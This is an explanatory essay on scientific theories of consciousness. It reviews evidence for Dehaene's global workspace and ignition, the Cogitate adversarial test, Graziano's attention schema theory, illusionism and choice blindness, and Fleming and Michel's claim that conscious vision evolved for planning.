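In 2006 Dehaene and colleagues sorted stimuli according to how strong their signal is and whether the person attends to them.

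| | Signal | Attention | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Weak or interrupted | Present or absent | Fades as it moves up the system, though with attention it can reach the level of meaning |
| Preconscious | Strong | Elsewhere | Intense, but confined to sensory and motor processors |
| Conscious | Strong | On the stimulus | Spreads to parietal and frontal areas and lasts as long as the person needs it |

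A masked word is subliminal, and trying harder won't make it visible. The song on the radio is preconscious if the driver is too busy with the route to notice it, because the signal is strong enough that the driver could hear it by paying attention.

The preconscious category is the most disputed, because Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme think that people experience some of its contents without having access to them. The letters in the rows that Sperling's tone didn't pick out would be an example.

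*La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Sergent and colleagues flashed a faint striped patch for 50 milliseconds and drew attention to its location only after it had disappeared. The late cue improved people's judgments of the stripes and made them more likely to report seeing the patch. Dehaene takes this to mean that a late cue can trigger a conscious perception that would not otherwise have occurred. Block could reply that the cue gave people access to a faint experience that they would otherwise have forgotten.

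### One thing at a time

The *attentional blink* is the best-known evidence for the bottleneck. People watch a rapid stream of items and look for two targets. If the second comes within about 400 milliseconds of the first, they often miss it. This happens even if they don't have to do anything with the first target, as long as they see it. When the first target is so faint that people see it only some of the time, the blink occurs only on the trials when they do.

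In 2005, Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they rated how visible the second target was. The target was a word, such as the French for "five", among strings of random letters. Most ratings fell near the two ends of the scale. The brain's responses to seen and unseen words were the same for about the first 180 milliseconds and diverged at around 270 milliseconds. Two later waves, which peaked at 436 and 576 milliseconds, were present for seen words and largely absent for missed ones. A wave that usually reflects a word's meaning was partly preserved for missed words, so the brain had apparently done some of the reading before the word failed to reach awareness.

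The bottleneck can also delay the processing of a stimulus without keeping it out of consciousness. Suppose that a task takes 100 milliseconds of perception, 300 of central processing and 100 to produce a response, and that only the central stage has to be done one task at a time. If two such tasks start together, the first will take 500 milliseconds and the second 800, because the second has to wait for the central stage. If the second stimulus comes 200 milliseconds after the first, its response time falls to 600, and if it comes 300 milliseconds after, there is no wait. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*.

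Mariano Sigman and Dehaene found the same pattern in the brain when people used one hand to report how numbers compared and the other to report the pitch of a sound. The brain's early response to the sound came at its usual time no matter how close together the two stimuli were. Its late response to the sound came much later when the tasks overlapped, while its responses to the number did not change.

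People don't notice this wait. When researchers asked them afterwards how long the second task had taken, they gave about the same time whether or not it had been delayed. They also judged that the second stimulus had arrived at or after the end of the first task. This supports Dehaene's view that the stimulus had been waiting outside consciousness. But the estimates came from memory, and people may have judged when the stimulus arrived partly by when they began to deal with it.

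The bottleneck doesn't depend on adult habits of reporting. Nineteen babies aged three and a half months saw a teddy bear and then a face at the edge of the screen. Their pupils responded to the face only when it came 1.2 seconds after the bear, so they may have something like the adult attentional blink, but much longer.

### Is ignition all or none?

The theory predicts that as a stimulus gets stronger, early activity should rise gradually and late activity should jump. Dehaene (2026) reviews several tests in *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*. In one, people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds and a mask 16 to 100 milliseconds later. The early responses grew with the gap, while the late response, at around 370 milliseconds, followed the same S-shaped curve as the proportion of digits people reported seeing.

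Researchers found a similar result in monkeys that had learned to report faint spots of light. When spots had the same contrast, activity in two visual areas was about as strong for those the monkeys missed as for those they reported, but neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired strongly when a monkey reported a spot. In people with electrodes in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, activity for seen and unseen stimuli began to differ after about 200 milliseconds. The thalamus then became synchronised with the prefrontal cortex.

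There is also some evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps to cause awareness. Fifteen patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex needed a longer gap between a digit and the mask that followed it to see the digit. Even when they named the digits as accurately as other people, they were less likely to say they had seen them. Most studies of awareness lack this kind of matched comparison, but damage that made people less willing to say "seen" would produce much the same result.

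Dehaene now treats "all or none" ignition as a first approximation. In a 2016 study, people judged the angle of stripes they said they hadn't seen and were right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Unseen stripes went through nearly all the same processing stages as seen ones but produced weaker and briefer activity. On this description, ignition is the point where brain activity for seen and unseen stimuli quickly diverges, not a gate that unseen stimuli never pass.

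An average can hide this separation. If half the trials produce an activity of 0 and half produce 10, the average is 5, the same as if every trial produced 5. But the standard deviation is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Sergent and colleagues used this reasoning in 2021, when they played vowels in noise at various volumes. Near the threshold of hearing, the brain's response varied most from trial to trial about 400 milliseconds after the sound began. From about 300 milliseconds, a model with two separate states fitted the data better than the alternatives.

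They then asked people only to listen. The late waves changed shape greatly, and the one usually associated with awareness disappeared, but the extra variability remained in the same period. This is good evidence that the brain settles into one of two states even when people don't have to report anything. Identifying those states as hearing and not hearing is an inference from the sessions in which people did report.

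### Awareness or reporting?

For years, Dehaene and others took the *P3b*, a large positive wave that usually starts about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, as a signature of awareness. But someone who sees a stimulus and has to report it also remembers it, makes a decision and prepares a response, and the wave could reflect any of these.

Pitts, Martinez and Hillyard (2012) separated awareness of a stimulus from its relevance to a task. They tested 38 people and excluded six because of noisy recordings. In the first phase, people did a distracting task and many didn't notice patterns in the background. They then learned about the patterns and repeated the task, now noticing the patterns but not needing them. In the last phase, the task was about the patterns themselves. The P3b appeared only in this phase, while an earlier, negative wave appeared whenever people were aware of the patterns.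 Pitts (2014) used the same approach to test fast brain rhythms as well as the P3. Several other groups have also failed to find a P3b for things that people see but don't need.

In 2024 Michael Cohen and colleagues varied how soon a mask followed a face. Sometimes people reported whether they had seen the face, and sometimes they only watched for a rare green circle. The P3b appeared only when people reported. But the brain's response 200 to 300 milliseconds after the face increased sharply at the threshold of visibility in both cases.

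Dehaene accepts this in *La "distillation" des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026), where he treats the P3b as a marker of what people do with a conscious content and allows that ignition itself can come earlier. The concession keeps the theory consistent with the evidence but makes it harder to test. Under rival theories that locate awareness in the visual areas, something decisive also happens before 300 milliseconds, so the late timing of ignition no longer sets the workspace theory apart.

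The location of ignition is just as contentious. A 2014 brain-scanning study presented a different image to each eye, so that what people saw kept switching, and tracked the switches through their eye movements and pupils. Frontal activity fell considerably when people didn't have to report what they saw. Recordings from monkeys point the other way. In a similar set-up with upward and downward motion, groups of prefrontal neurons switched on and off with the direction the monkey was seeing, even though it never had to report anything. The direction it saw was judged from its eye movements.

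In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Robin Stockart and colleagues (2026) review 37 articles on recordings from inside the human brain and note that researchers still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex is involved in conscious perception. They warn against reading too much into a missing effect, because scans and scalp recordings can fail to detect brief activity in small groups of neurons. Electrodes inside the brain pick up a signal 10 to 100 times clearer, but surgeons place them to investigate suspected epilepsy rather than to test a theory. Stockart and colleagues also point out that people who aren't asked to report what they saw may still privately make a judgment about it.

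In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) used a video game to get closer to a fair comparison. People played while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of trials, the researchers paused the game half a second after the picture appeared and asked players whether they had just seen something. They trained a computer program to tell seen from unseen trials by brain activity, then used it to label the other two thirds, where they had asked no question.

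In the trials with a question, awareness was accompanied by a negative wave at about 220–270 milliseconds and a second group of signals from about 320 to 550. The P3b came only at 800–1,000 milliseconds, well after the question. In the trials without a question, the first two appeared without the P3b.

The missing P3b is stronger evidence than the early signals. The program chose the "seen" trials because their brain activity resembled that of reported ones, so the early signals were to be expected in them. People also had a reason to decide silently each time whether they had seen a picture, since a question might follow any of them.

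### The Cogitate collaboration

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest test of the theory. The consortium included supporters of the workspace, supporters of its rival, integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a network's parts influence one another, and its supporters expect the network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count against it, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

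*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had brain scans, 102 had magnetic recordings from outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to spot two particular targets. In each block, two of the four categories were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could check whether the brain represented things that people saw but didn't need.

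| What the workspace theory predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The prefrontal cortex represents the category of a picture, even if it is irrelevant | Yes. Electrodes there told faces from objects about 70% of the time, for 0.2–0.4 seconds |
| It also represents other things people see, such as which way a face is turned | Mostly not. Orientation appeared only in the magnetic recordings, at 35% where guessing gives 33%. Identity did not appear |
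| Brief activity when a picture appears | Yes, at 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes |
| Another burst when the picture disappears | No. None of the 655 electrodes showed the predicted pattern of two bursts |
| Brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces or objects | Not on the agreed measure. A different measure, which the researchers added later, did show it |

Decoding from the corresponding recordings at the back of the brain distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture was shown, and it also distinguished orientations. The results supported integrated information theory no better overall, because the sustained synchrony it predicted in that region did not appear.

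Weak equipment is unlikely to explain the missing burst at the end, because the same electrodes responded strongly to the start of the same pictures, and electrodes in visual areas responded to the end. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the screen going blank is a clear change in what people see, and that something in the workspace should have responded to it.

Dehaene answers that people probably weren't attending to the picture's disappearance. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which both sides signed before the results, had limited the prediction to disappearances that people consciously detect. Dehaene adds that the experiment included no unseen pictures, so it couldn't separate conscious from unconscious activity, and that the recordings were probably too coarse to pick up orientation in the prefrontal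 cortex.

Dehaene and three colleagues, including Alex Lepauvre and Lucia Melloni from the neutral side of the consortium, tested the point about attention in another experiment. They gave people a second task, a decision about a sound, at the moment when a picture appeared or disappeared. The picture's appearance slowed the second task considerably, even if the picture was irrelevant, but its disappearance had very little effect. The picture therefore seems to have occupied the bottleneck for a short, fixed time, as the prefrontal activity had suggested.

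That is a successful prediction about the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that people were aware of the picture only briefly. Before the experiment, the workspace theory allowed the experience to continue between two bursts while the brain stored the picture silently. Dehaene now suggests that the experience itself may be as brief as the burst, and *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail* (Dehaene, 2026) treats any content that goes silent as unconscious until the brain reactivates it. If so, someone who gazes at a face for a second and a half might be aware of it for only a fraction of that time. This is possible, given how much people overlook, but the evidence comes from measuring how long the workspace was busy, so it shows how long the experience lasted only if we already accept that experience and workspace activity are the same thing.

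According to the commentary *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the more important lesson is in the measurements, partly because other theories make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex. A companion test in monkeys and mice will allow recordings from single neurons. In the plan for that test, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the workspace theory no longer makes a strong prediction about what happens when a stimulus ends. That is a reasonable revision after a failed prediction, but it also removes one of the few predictions that could have clearly shown the theory to be wrong.

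### Does the mechanism fit the memo?

A global workspace broadcasts one content and holds back the rest. This is selection, which is different from summarising, and the broadcast copies the content without shortening it. If the workspace receives "a face" instead of a million points of light, some earlier process has already done most of the summarising.

An experiment by Sébastien Marti and Dehaene suggests that the brain processes many images before selecting one to report. People saw 12 images at a rate of nine a second and had to report the target, which was inside a green frame. From recordings of their brain activity, a computer program could identify every image, including those people had no reason to report. Activity then increased gradually for the target and a few of its neighbours at about 170 milliseconds, followed at about 370 milliseconds by an all-or-none increase that matched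 what people reported. Dehaene interprets the early processing of all 12 images as unconscious, although people may have glimpsed some of the others and forgotten them.

Ignition does not require an outside stimulus. In an unpublished study with three monkeys, Liping Wang's group and Dehaene flashed two locations for 17 milliseconds each and masked them. One pattern of prefrontal activity rose in proportion to the contrast of the flash, while a second pattern, which held the location in memory, appeared all at once. When there was no flash, activity representing the location the monkey later reported was already slightly higher than activity for the other locations, and it passed into memory in the same way. The mechanism seems to select the strongest candidate, whether or not a stimulus produced it.

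The memo comparison does fit the step where an uncertain estimate settles into a single interpretation. Jean-Rémi King and Dehaene proposed that "I saw it" is the result of a difficult perceptual decision. They later tested the idea with masked stimuli, making most of them easy to see in some blocks and hard to see in others. The response in the last stage of processing depended almost entirely on whether people said they had seen the target, and hardly at all on how long it had been visible. Ignition could therefore be the stage where the summary leaves out the odds of each interpretation. The brain still keeps some of that information, since second guesses and confidence judgments can recover it.

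Cogitate's results come closest to showing a real summary, because a prefrontal cortex that registers a face but not which way it is turned holds a shorter description than the visual areas do. Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract contents, such as categories. But participants could see which way the faces were turned, which they shouldn't have been able to do if awareness consists in what the prefrontal cortex broadcasts.

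Dehaene can argue that the recordings were too coarse, and the finer detail found in monkey neurons partly supports this. Another reply is to count the visual areas as part of the conscious state. Dehaene and Naccache described the neurons that represent a content as joining a brain-wide pattern of activity, rather than sending a copy of the content elsewhere. On that reading, the prefrontal cortex may hold something like a label while the detail stays in the visual areas, and the person is aware of both. Awareness would still be selective, but the selected content wouldn't need to be a summary.

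The comparison with a president is also misleading because the workspace has no single reader. Its contents go to many processors, none of which is conscious on its own, and the person's decision results from how those processors use them. On this point Dehaene follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who likened consciousness to "fame in the brain".

The workspace does seem to be needed for manipulating information once it has been selected. In a 2019 experiment, people saw a masked dot and, after a delay, a letter that told them to report its position or a position 120 degrees further round. They did better than chance even when they said they hadn't seen the dot. During the delay, a change in brain rhythms that accompanies conscious memory was much stronger for dots they had seen. Once the letter appeared, this change was strong for both seen and unseen dots, and the recordings showed the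 remembered position reappearing and then moving round to the answer. Dehaene concludes that the brain can store a location unconsciously but has to bring it into the workspace to rotate it. On the unseen trials, people may have been consciously rotating what felt like a guess.

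## Could awareness be a simplified model of the brain's own attention?

A driver who notices the low-fuel light can say "The light is on", which describes the car, and "I can see the light", which describes the driver. A global workspace might explain how information about the light reaches the brain's systems for speech, but the second statement also requires some information about what the driver's own brain is doing.

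That information would also be a summary, but of the brain's activity rather than the world. In his *attention schema theory*, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that this information is a simplified model of the brain's own attention, and that people's claims to be aware of things come from this model.

### From attention to awareness

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, explain the idea with someone who is looking at an apple. The argument goes roughly as follows:

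1. The brain's signals about the apple compete with its signals about everything else in view, and they win. In this theory, winning the competition is what attention is. The winning signals have much more influence on memory and behaviour.
2. The brain has to control this competition, because a sudden noise can pull attention away and a useless object can hold it. Engineers have found that it is easier to control a complicated system with a simple model of its current state and how it behaves.
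3. The brain therefore builds a model of its attention, the *attention schema*. It links a representation of the person to a representation of the apple.
4. The model contains nothing about neurons or competing signals, because such detail is useless for control. It represents only that the person has taken mental hold of the apple and can act on it.
5. People can report only what their brains have information about. Someone whose information about attention is this sketch will describe something invisible and immaterial inside them that takes hold of objects, and will call it awareness.

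When Graziano and Webb write that the brain "concludes" it is aware, they mean that it contains the information needed to support that claim, just as it contains the information needed to say that an apple is red. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the visual system represents simply as red. In the same way, they propose, the brain represents a complicated competition between signals simply as being aware of something.

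They also compare the attention schema to the *body schema*, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. The body schema doesn't include bones or muscle attachments, but people can use it to get into a car without hitting their heads. Women who wore feathered hats learned to avoid hitting the feathers. The body schema can be wrong. Someone who keeps one hand still under a table for a few minutes will have trouble pointing to it from above. If something nudges the hand towards a cup and the schema doesn't register the change, the person will reach too far and may knock the cup over.

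If awareness is a model of attention, it should sometimes be wrong. A faint stimulus might draw a person's attention without the model registering it, so the person would attend to something they said they couldn't see. They should also control that attention poorly, as people do with an arm whose position they have lost track of. The finding that faint motion distracted people more than visible motion did would be an example.

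### Attention to cues that people didn't see

In *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (2016), Webb, Kean and Graziano derived three predictions from what happens to an arm when the body schema fails, and tested each in a separate experiment.

| An arm without a good model | Prediction for attention without awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It wobbles | Attention to a relevant cue is less steady | Attention to seen spots stayed about level. Attention to unseen spots varied over time |
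| It can't easily leave an unwanted position | Attention doesn't move away from a useless cue as it normally would | Attention avoided seen spots after about half a second. For unseen spots it only faded to zero |
| Outside forces push it about more | The strength of the stimulus matters more | The contrast of a faint dot had a strong effect on attention when people didn't see the dot, and a weak one when they did |

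In the first two experiments, a white spot flashed for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right. People reported seeing it on 30% of trials when rings appeared on both sides immediately afterward, and on 80% when the rings appeared 50 milliseconds later. After the rings, a tilted line appeared on one side, and people reported its tilt as fast as they could. The researchers measured how much attention the spot had drawn by how much faster people responded when the line was on the same side as the spot. They tested five delays between the spot and the line, from 165 to 590 milliseconds, with 15 people for each.

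In the first experiment, people had to say at the end of each trial whether they had seen the spot. In the second, a new group of 75 people did the same task without the question, so they had no reason to attend to the spot. People normally attend to an irrelevant flash and then briefly avoid attending to that place. This effect, called *inhibition of return*, may help them search new places. It occurred only when the timing allowed people to see the spot.

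Unseen spots didn't draw less attention overall than seen ones, and at 270 milliseconds in the first experiment they drew more. We wouldn't expect this if an unseen spot were just a weaker version of a seen one. But the rings also came at different times in the two conditions, which could affect how attention develops regardless of awareness. Each person was tested at only one delay, so the results show that attention differed between groups tested at different delays, not that any one person's attention fluctuated. In the first experiment, people who saw the spot also had to remember it until the question, which gave them a reason to keep attending to it.

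Webb and colleagues accept that deliberate control might explain the first experiment, but argue that it can't explain the other two, because inhibition of return is automatic and the third experiment measured attention only 50 milliseconds after the dot appeared. That rules out a deliberate decision but not a difference in signal strength. A dot's pull on attention might rise steeply with signal strength at first and then level off. Seen dots probably produced stronger signals, so extra contrast would have added little to their pull. But then seen dots should also have drawn more attention overall, and there was no significant difference.

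Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (2020). A cue appeared, and half a second later a target appeared either in the same place or 3.5 degrees to its left or right. On 70% of trials the target appeared on one particular side of the cue, so people could learn to shift their attention that way. When people saw the cue, they responded faster to targets in the cue's place, and faster to targets on the likelier side than on the other side, even if they hadn't noticed the rule. When they didn't see the cue, it still drew attention to its own place, but the learned shift was impaired.

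Graziano's theory predicts this combination. To shift attention away from the cue, the brain needs a model of its attention to the cue, but it doesn't need a model of its attention to the rule. The cue still drew attention, which shows that the brain had registered its position to within a few degrees. But the signals may have differed in strength between the two conditions. A weak trace might draw attention but fade before a learned shift can use it.

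Two recent studies bear on the theory, though neither was designed to test it. Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, asked 27 people to remember the height at which a shape appeared. A visible cue told them which side the shape would probably be on but was wrong about a fifth of the time. When people saw the shape, a wrong cue reduced their sensitivity (d′) from 3.19 to 2.32, equivalent to a fall from about 94% correct to 88% for someone with no bias. When flash suppression hid the shape, d′ fell from 0.15 to −0.07, or from about 53% correct to chance. So people could redirect their attention to a shape they saw on the unexpected side but showed no sign of doing so for a hidden one.

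This fits the theory, but people learned so little about the hidden shapes, even when the cue was right, that a wrong cue could hardly have reduced their learning. Also, the theory is about controlling attention that a stimulus has already drawn, and the hidden shape on the unexpected side may not have drawn any.

In *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026) used a mirror device to show a cue to one eye and then a letter to the same eye or the other. People couldn't tell which eye had received the cue or the letter, but at a delay of 100 milliseconds they responded about 7 to 13 milliseconds faster when both went to the same eye. The benefit had gone by 200 milliseconds, and inhibition of return, a slowing of responses to a recently cued place, did not appear even at 800. The researchers suggest that inhibition of return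 may require conscious access to where the cue was. But the cue was visible, and both it and the letter always seemed to be in the centre of the screen. Inhibition of return to that place would have slowed responses equally for both eyes, so the experiment could not have detected it.

Fuentes and Valle-Inclán interpret their results through the global workspace theory: the cue affects attention before its signal is strong enough for conscious access. The theory can explain the other experiments in a similar way. If the systems that regulate attention get information mainly from the workspace, they can't do much about a cue that never reached it. Graziano's theory requires a model of attention to the cue, whereas the workspace theory requires only information about the cue. None of these experiments distinguishes the theories, because seeing the cue provides both the model and the information.

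### Does a control model have to be felt?

Thorat and Chopra point out that the theory depends on two inferences. The first is that the brain may have a model of attention, since people control attention better when they are aware of what they attend to. The second is that people may use this model when they say that they are aware of something. Computer simulations support the engineering part of the argument. In one from 2024, a representation of attention emerged because keeping track of attention was useful, and it did not need to be a perfect copy. But neither the simulations nor the experiments with unseen cues test whether people's claims to be aware come from such a model.

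A model of attention doesn't seem to need experience to be useful for control, just as a satellite navigation system doesn't need it to plan a route. Graziano replies that the theory does not say that information becomes conscious by entering the attention schema, and Wilterson and colleagues say explicitly that none of the schema's contents become conscious. The theory instead tries to explain why people believe and say that they have an inner experience. This answer is clear, but it will disappoint anyone who wanted to know why there is an experience to talk about.

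Even as an explanation of what people say, the account has a gap. The body schema also leaves out mechanism, yet nobody concludes that their arm is immaterial. Graziano and Webb would answer that an arm has a definite place and edges while attention doesn't, so a model of attention will depict something vague. But leaving out the mechanism is different from representing attention as having none. Most people have little idea how a refrigerator keeps food cold, and they don't conclude that it has no machinery. An incomplete model may explain why people can't describe how awareness works, but not why experience seems impossible to reduce to anything physical. The philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer have made related objections.

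Several commentators, including the philosophers Keith Frankish and Thomas Metzinger, have asked why the brain would model only its attention rather than build a more general "mind schema" (reported in Graziano, 2020). Dehaene, in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, compares the attention schema to self-monitoring in the workspace theory, but thinks the prefrontal cortex must also model what the person knows, such as "I can't speak Chinese". A broader model might also account for GY's bets, which a model of attention doesn't obviously explain.

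The theory's flexibility also makes it hard to refute. Graziano and Webb expect attention without awareness, because the model can fail to register attention. They think awareness without attention is unlikely but don't rule it out, because the model could also register attention where there is none. The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* describes a study of inattentional blindness led by Phillips. Many people who said they hadn't noticed an unexpected object could still answer questions about it better than chance. Phillips thinks this undermines theories, including Graziano's, that use inattentional blindness as evidence that awareness needs attention. Graziano could reply that the object had drawn a little attention, or that the answers came from unconscious processing.

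### The user illusion

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett compared consciousness to a computer display. Someone who drags a letter from one folder to another sees a sheet of paper move across a desktop. Inside the machine there is no paper or folder, and the stored letter may not move. The software may only change an entry in a list that records where things are. Computer designers called this kind of display a *user illusion*, and Dennett argued that consciousness is the brain's user illusion of itself.

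The desktop is a lossy summary because it hides almost everything the computer is doing, but it also shows things that aren't there. The memo in Dehaene's comparison leaves out most of what the agency knows, but everything in it could be true. On Dennett's view, the beliefs we form about our minds through introspection are partly false, and they are useful for the same reason the desktop is. People can use them to direct their own behaviour and explain themselves to others without knowing anything about neurons.

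The desktop comparison fails in one respect, because a computer's user is outside it, whereas Dennett thought that the brain's display, like the workspace, has no single reader. Wilterson and colleagues acknowledge that attention schema theory has much in common with Dennett's view. The theory adds that the display's function is to control attention, which the desktop comparison doesn't specify.

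*Illusionism* is the view that experience seems to have special properties that it lacks. Illusionists accept that people see colours and feel pain, in the sense that the brain registers these things, reacts to them and reports them. They deny that these states also have a private, indescribable quality beyond anything they do. McQueen (2018), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, explains that this view is attractive because it replaces the hard problem (why brain processes should come with experience at all) with the "illusion problem" (how introspection misrepresents our experiences as having such qualities). Scientists know how to approach the second kind of problem because they have explained many other illusions.

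In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano argues that the brain's models are never fully accurate, so any working theory of consciousness will almost certainly need some element of illusionism. This is plausible, but it supports only a mild version of illusionism. Red is a poor description of the light from an apple, but the light is still there. Similarly, people could be wrong about many details of their experience without being wrong that it has a quality. To establish the stronger version, which denies that it has one, illusionists need a reason to think that introspection is wrong on that point.

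Critics also object that an illusion has to appear to someone. A folder icon on a computer screen isn't a real paper folder, but the picture is real, and the user sees it. If experience is an illusion, the illusion itself seems to be an experience. Illusionists answer that the person has a false belief about their own state, and that a false belief doesn't need any special felt quality. This answer is consistent, but it probably won't convince people who find it obvious that pain hurts.

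### Made-up reasons

Evidence that people misdescribe their own minds would make illusionism more credible. The best-known example concerns people's reasons for doing things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

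In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named a brand of detergent. Those who had learned pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across several examples like this, the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead offer whatever explanation seems plausible. People who only hear a description of the situation tend to offer much the same explanation.

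The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new one if it was no worse than the one before. Shoppers would then usually choose the final pair, but they would be right to say they hadn't chosen it for its position.

A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the researchers knew which reasons were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but on three trials used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected.

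People noticed at the time on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. On the other trials, people usually explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The explanations were about as specific and confident as those for real choices. Johansson and Hall called the effect *choice blindness*. In a later study, shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas detected no more than a third of the switches.

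Some people may have noticed a switch and been too polite to mention it, but the questions afterwards should have picked up many of them. The best evidence for limiting the conclusion comes from a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, which repeated the experiment but had an interviewer first help people describe carefully how they had made some of their choices. After these interviews, people detected the switch 80% of the time. The interview may have strengthened their memory of the face as well as improved their access to their reasons. Either way, people's failure to notice the switch in the original experiment wasn't an unavoidable limit on self-knowledge.

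These experiments show that a person's confident, detailed explanation of a choice is poor evidence of why they made it. This matters for Graziano's and Dennett's theories because it shows that people can sincerely misdescribe their own minds without noticing. If people rely on a simple theory of why they act, they might also rely on a simple theory of what awareness is.

But errors about causes don't show that people are wrong about what they experience. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people do know their current sensations and what they are attending to. The man who liked earrings was wrong about why he had chosen the photograph, but there were earrings in the photograph he was holding. The people in virtual reality who didn't notice that most of the scene was grey are better evidence of mistakes about experience, because they seem to have overestimated how much colour they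 were seeing. But a mistake about how much they experienced leaves open whether experience has the special quality that illusionists deny.

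## Did evolution favour conscious vision because it supports planning?

Feathers help birds fly, but some dinosaurs had feathers before any animal used them for powered flight, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) note in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*. Similarly, conscious vision might help people plan but have evolved for another reason, or for none.

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel argue that it did evolve for planning. In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 34 commentaries on their article, along with their reply. The article's argument has five steps:

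1. Visual awareness is slow. It can take 350 milliseconds or more, so it isn't for immediate reactions.
2. Slow vision is worth having only if an animal has time before it must act, and for that it has to see danger from far away.
3. Vertebrates began to live on land around 400 million years ago, which extended their visual range about a hundredfold.
4. An animal with time to spare can plan by simulating what might happen. It then has to tell what it perceives from what it only simulates, an ability known as *reality monitoring*.
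5. Conscious vision arose with reality monitoring.

If they are right, most fish see without any visual experience.

### How late is awareness?

The first step relies on *postdiction*, in which a later event changes how people see an earlier one. For example, if a mask that appears 70 milliseconds after a target can hide it, the target had presumably not reached awareness by then. In general, if an event can still change a percept after some delay, awareness of that percept seems to take at least that long.

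Some of these delays are much longer than 70 milliseconds. When a rectangle interrupts a straight line, the two visible parts look misaligned, even if the rectangle appears 200 milliseconds after them. The longest delays come from experiments by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), who showed people a moving stream of line pairs, each made of two vertical bars, one above the other. If the bars in the first pair were slightly out of line, the whole stream looked out of line, and people could say which way the bars were shifted 75% of the time. But if a pair with the opposite shift appeared up to 450 milliseconds later, the two shifts cancelled out and people did no better than chance, even when they knew about the display and concentrated on the first pair.

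A shifted pair that appears 100 milliseconds into the stream doesn't cancel out with an opposite pair at 550 milliseconds, although the gap between them is also 450 milliseconds. The brain seems to collect evidence during a window that closes about 450 milliseconds after the stream begins. Fleming and Michel conclude that people weren't aware of the first pair's shift before the window closed, because otherwise they could have reported it.

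Phillips objects that this assumes a single moment at which a stimulus becomes conscious. People may become aware of something quickly but roughly, and their experience may then change as the brain processes more of it. They could see the first shift for an instant and lose it when the opposite one arrives. Phillips cites masking experiments by Lachter and Durgin, in which people tried to tell a target with a mask from masks alone. They did much better when they answered quickly than slowly, as if they had briefly had the information and then lost it.

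Fleming and Michel would probably say that the quick answers came from unconscious processing. Phillips thinks they can't assume this, because whether fast actions are unconscious is part of the dispute. But masks of this kind stop working at a delay of about 130 milliseconds, so the experiments don't show that people briefly have access to the first pair in the moving lines. Researchers could test this by asking for the fastest possible answers with the moving lines too.

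Another experiment seems to favour Fleming and Michel, but not decisively. If a dot appears on the left and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, people see it move across. Cowan and Greenspahn (1995) asked people to respond either when the dot passed the middle or when it reached the end. On half the trials it reappeared on the left, so nobody could anticipate the motion. If people first saw the dot on the right and then filled in its path, they should have responded faster to its arrival, but response times were the same. Phillips answers that people may detect that something moved at the same moment as they detect the second dot, and see the path only later. The experiment doesn't rule out this kind of early, partial awareness.

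Arstila and Railo argue in *Too slow to see?* that conscious perception can emerge about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus and guide behaviour, and that the long delays come from rare effects. Fleming and Michel acknowledge that 450 milliseconds may be an extreme case. A fast baseball reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so awareness could affect the swing for the last 175 milliseconds if it takes 200 to emerge, but only for the last 25 if it takes 350.

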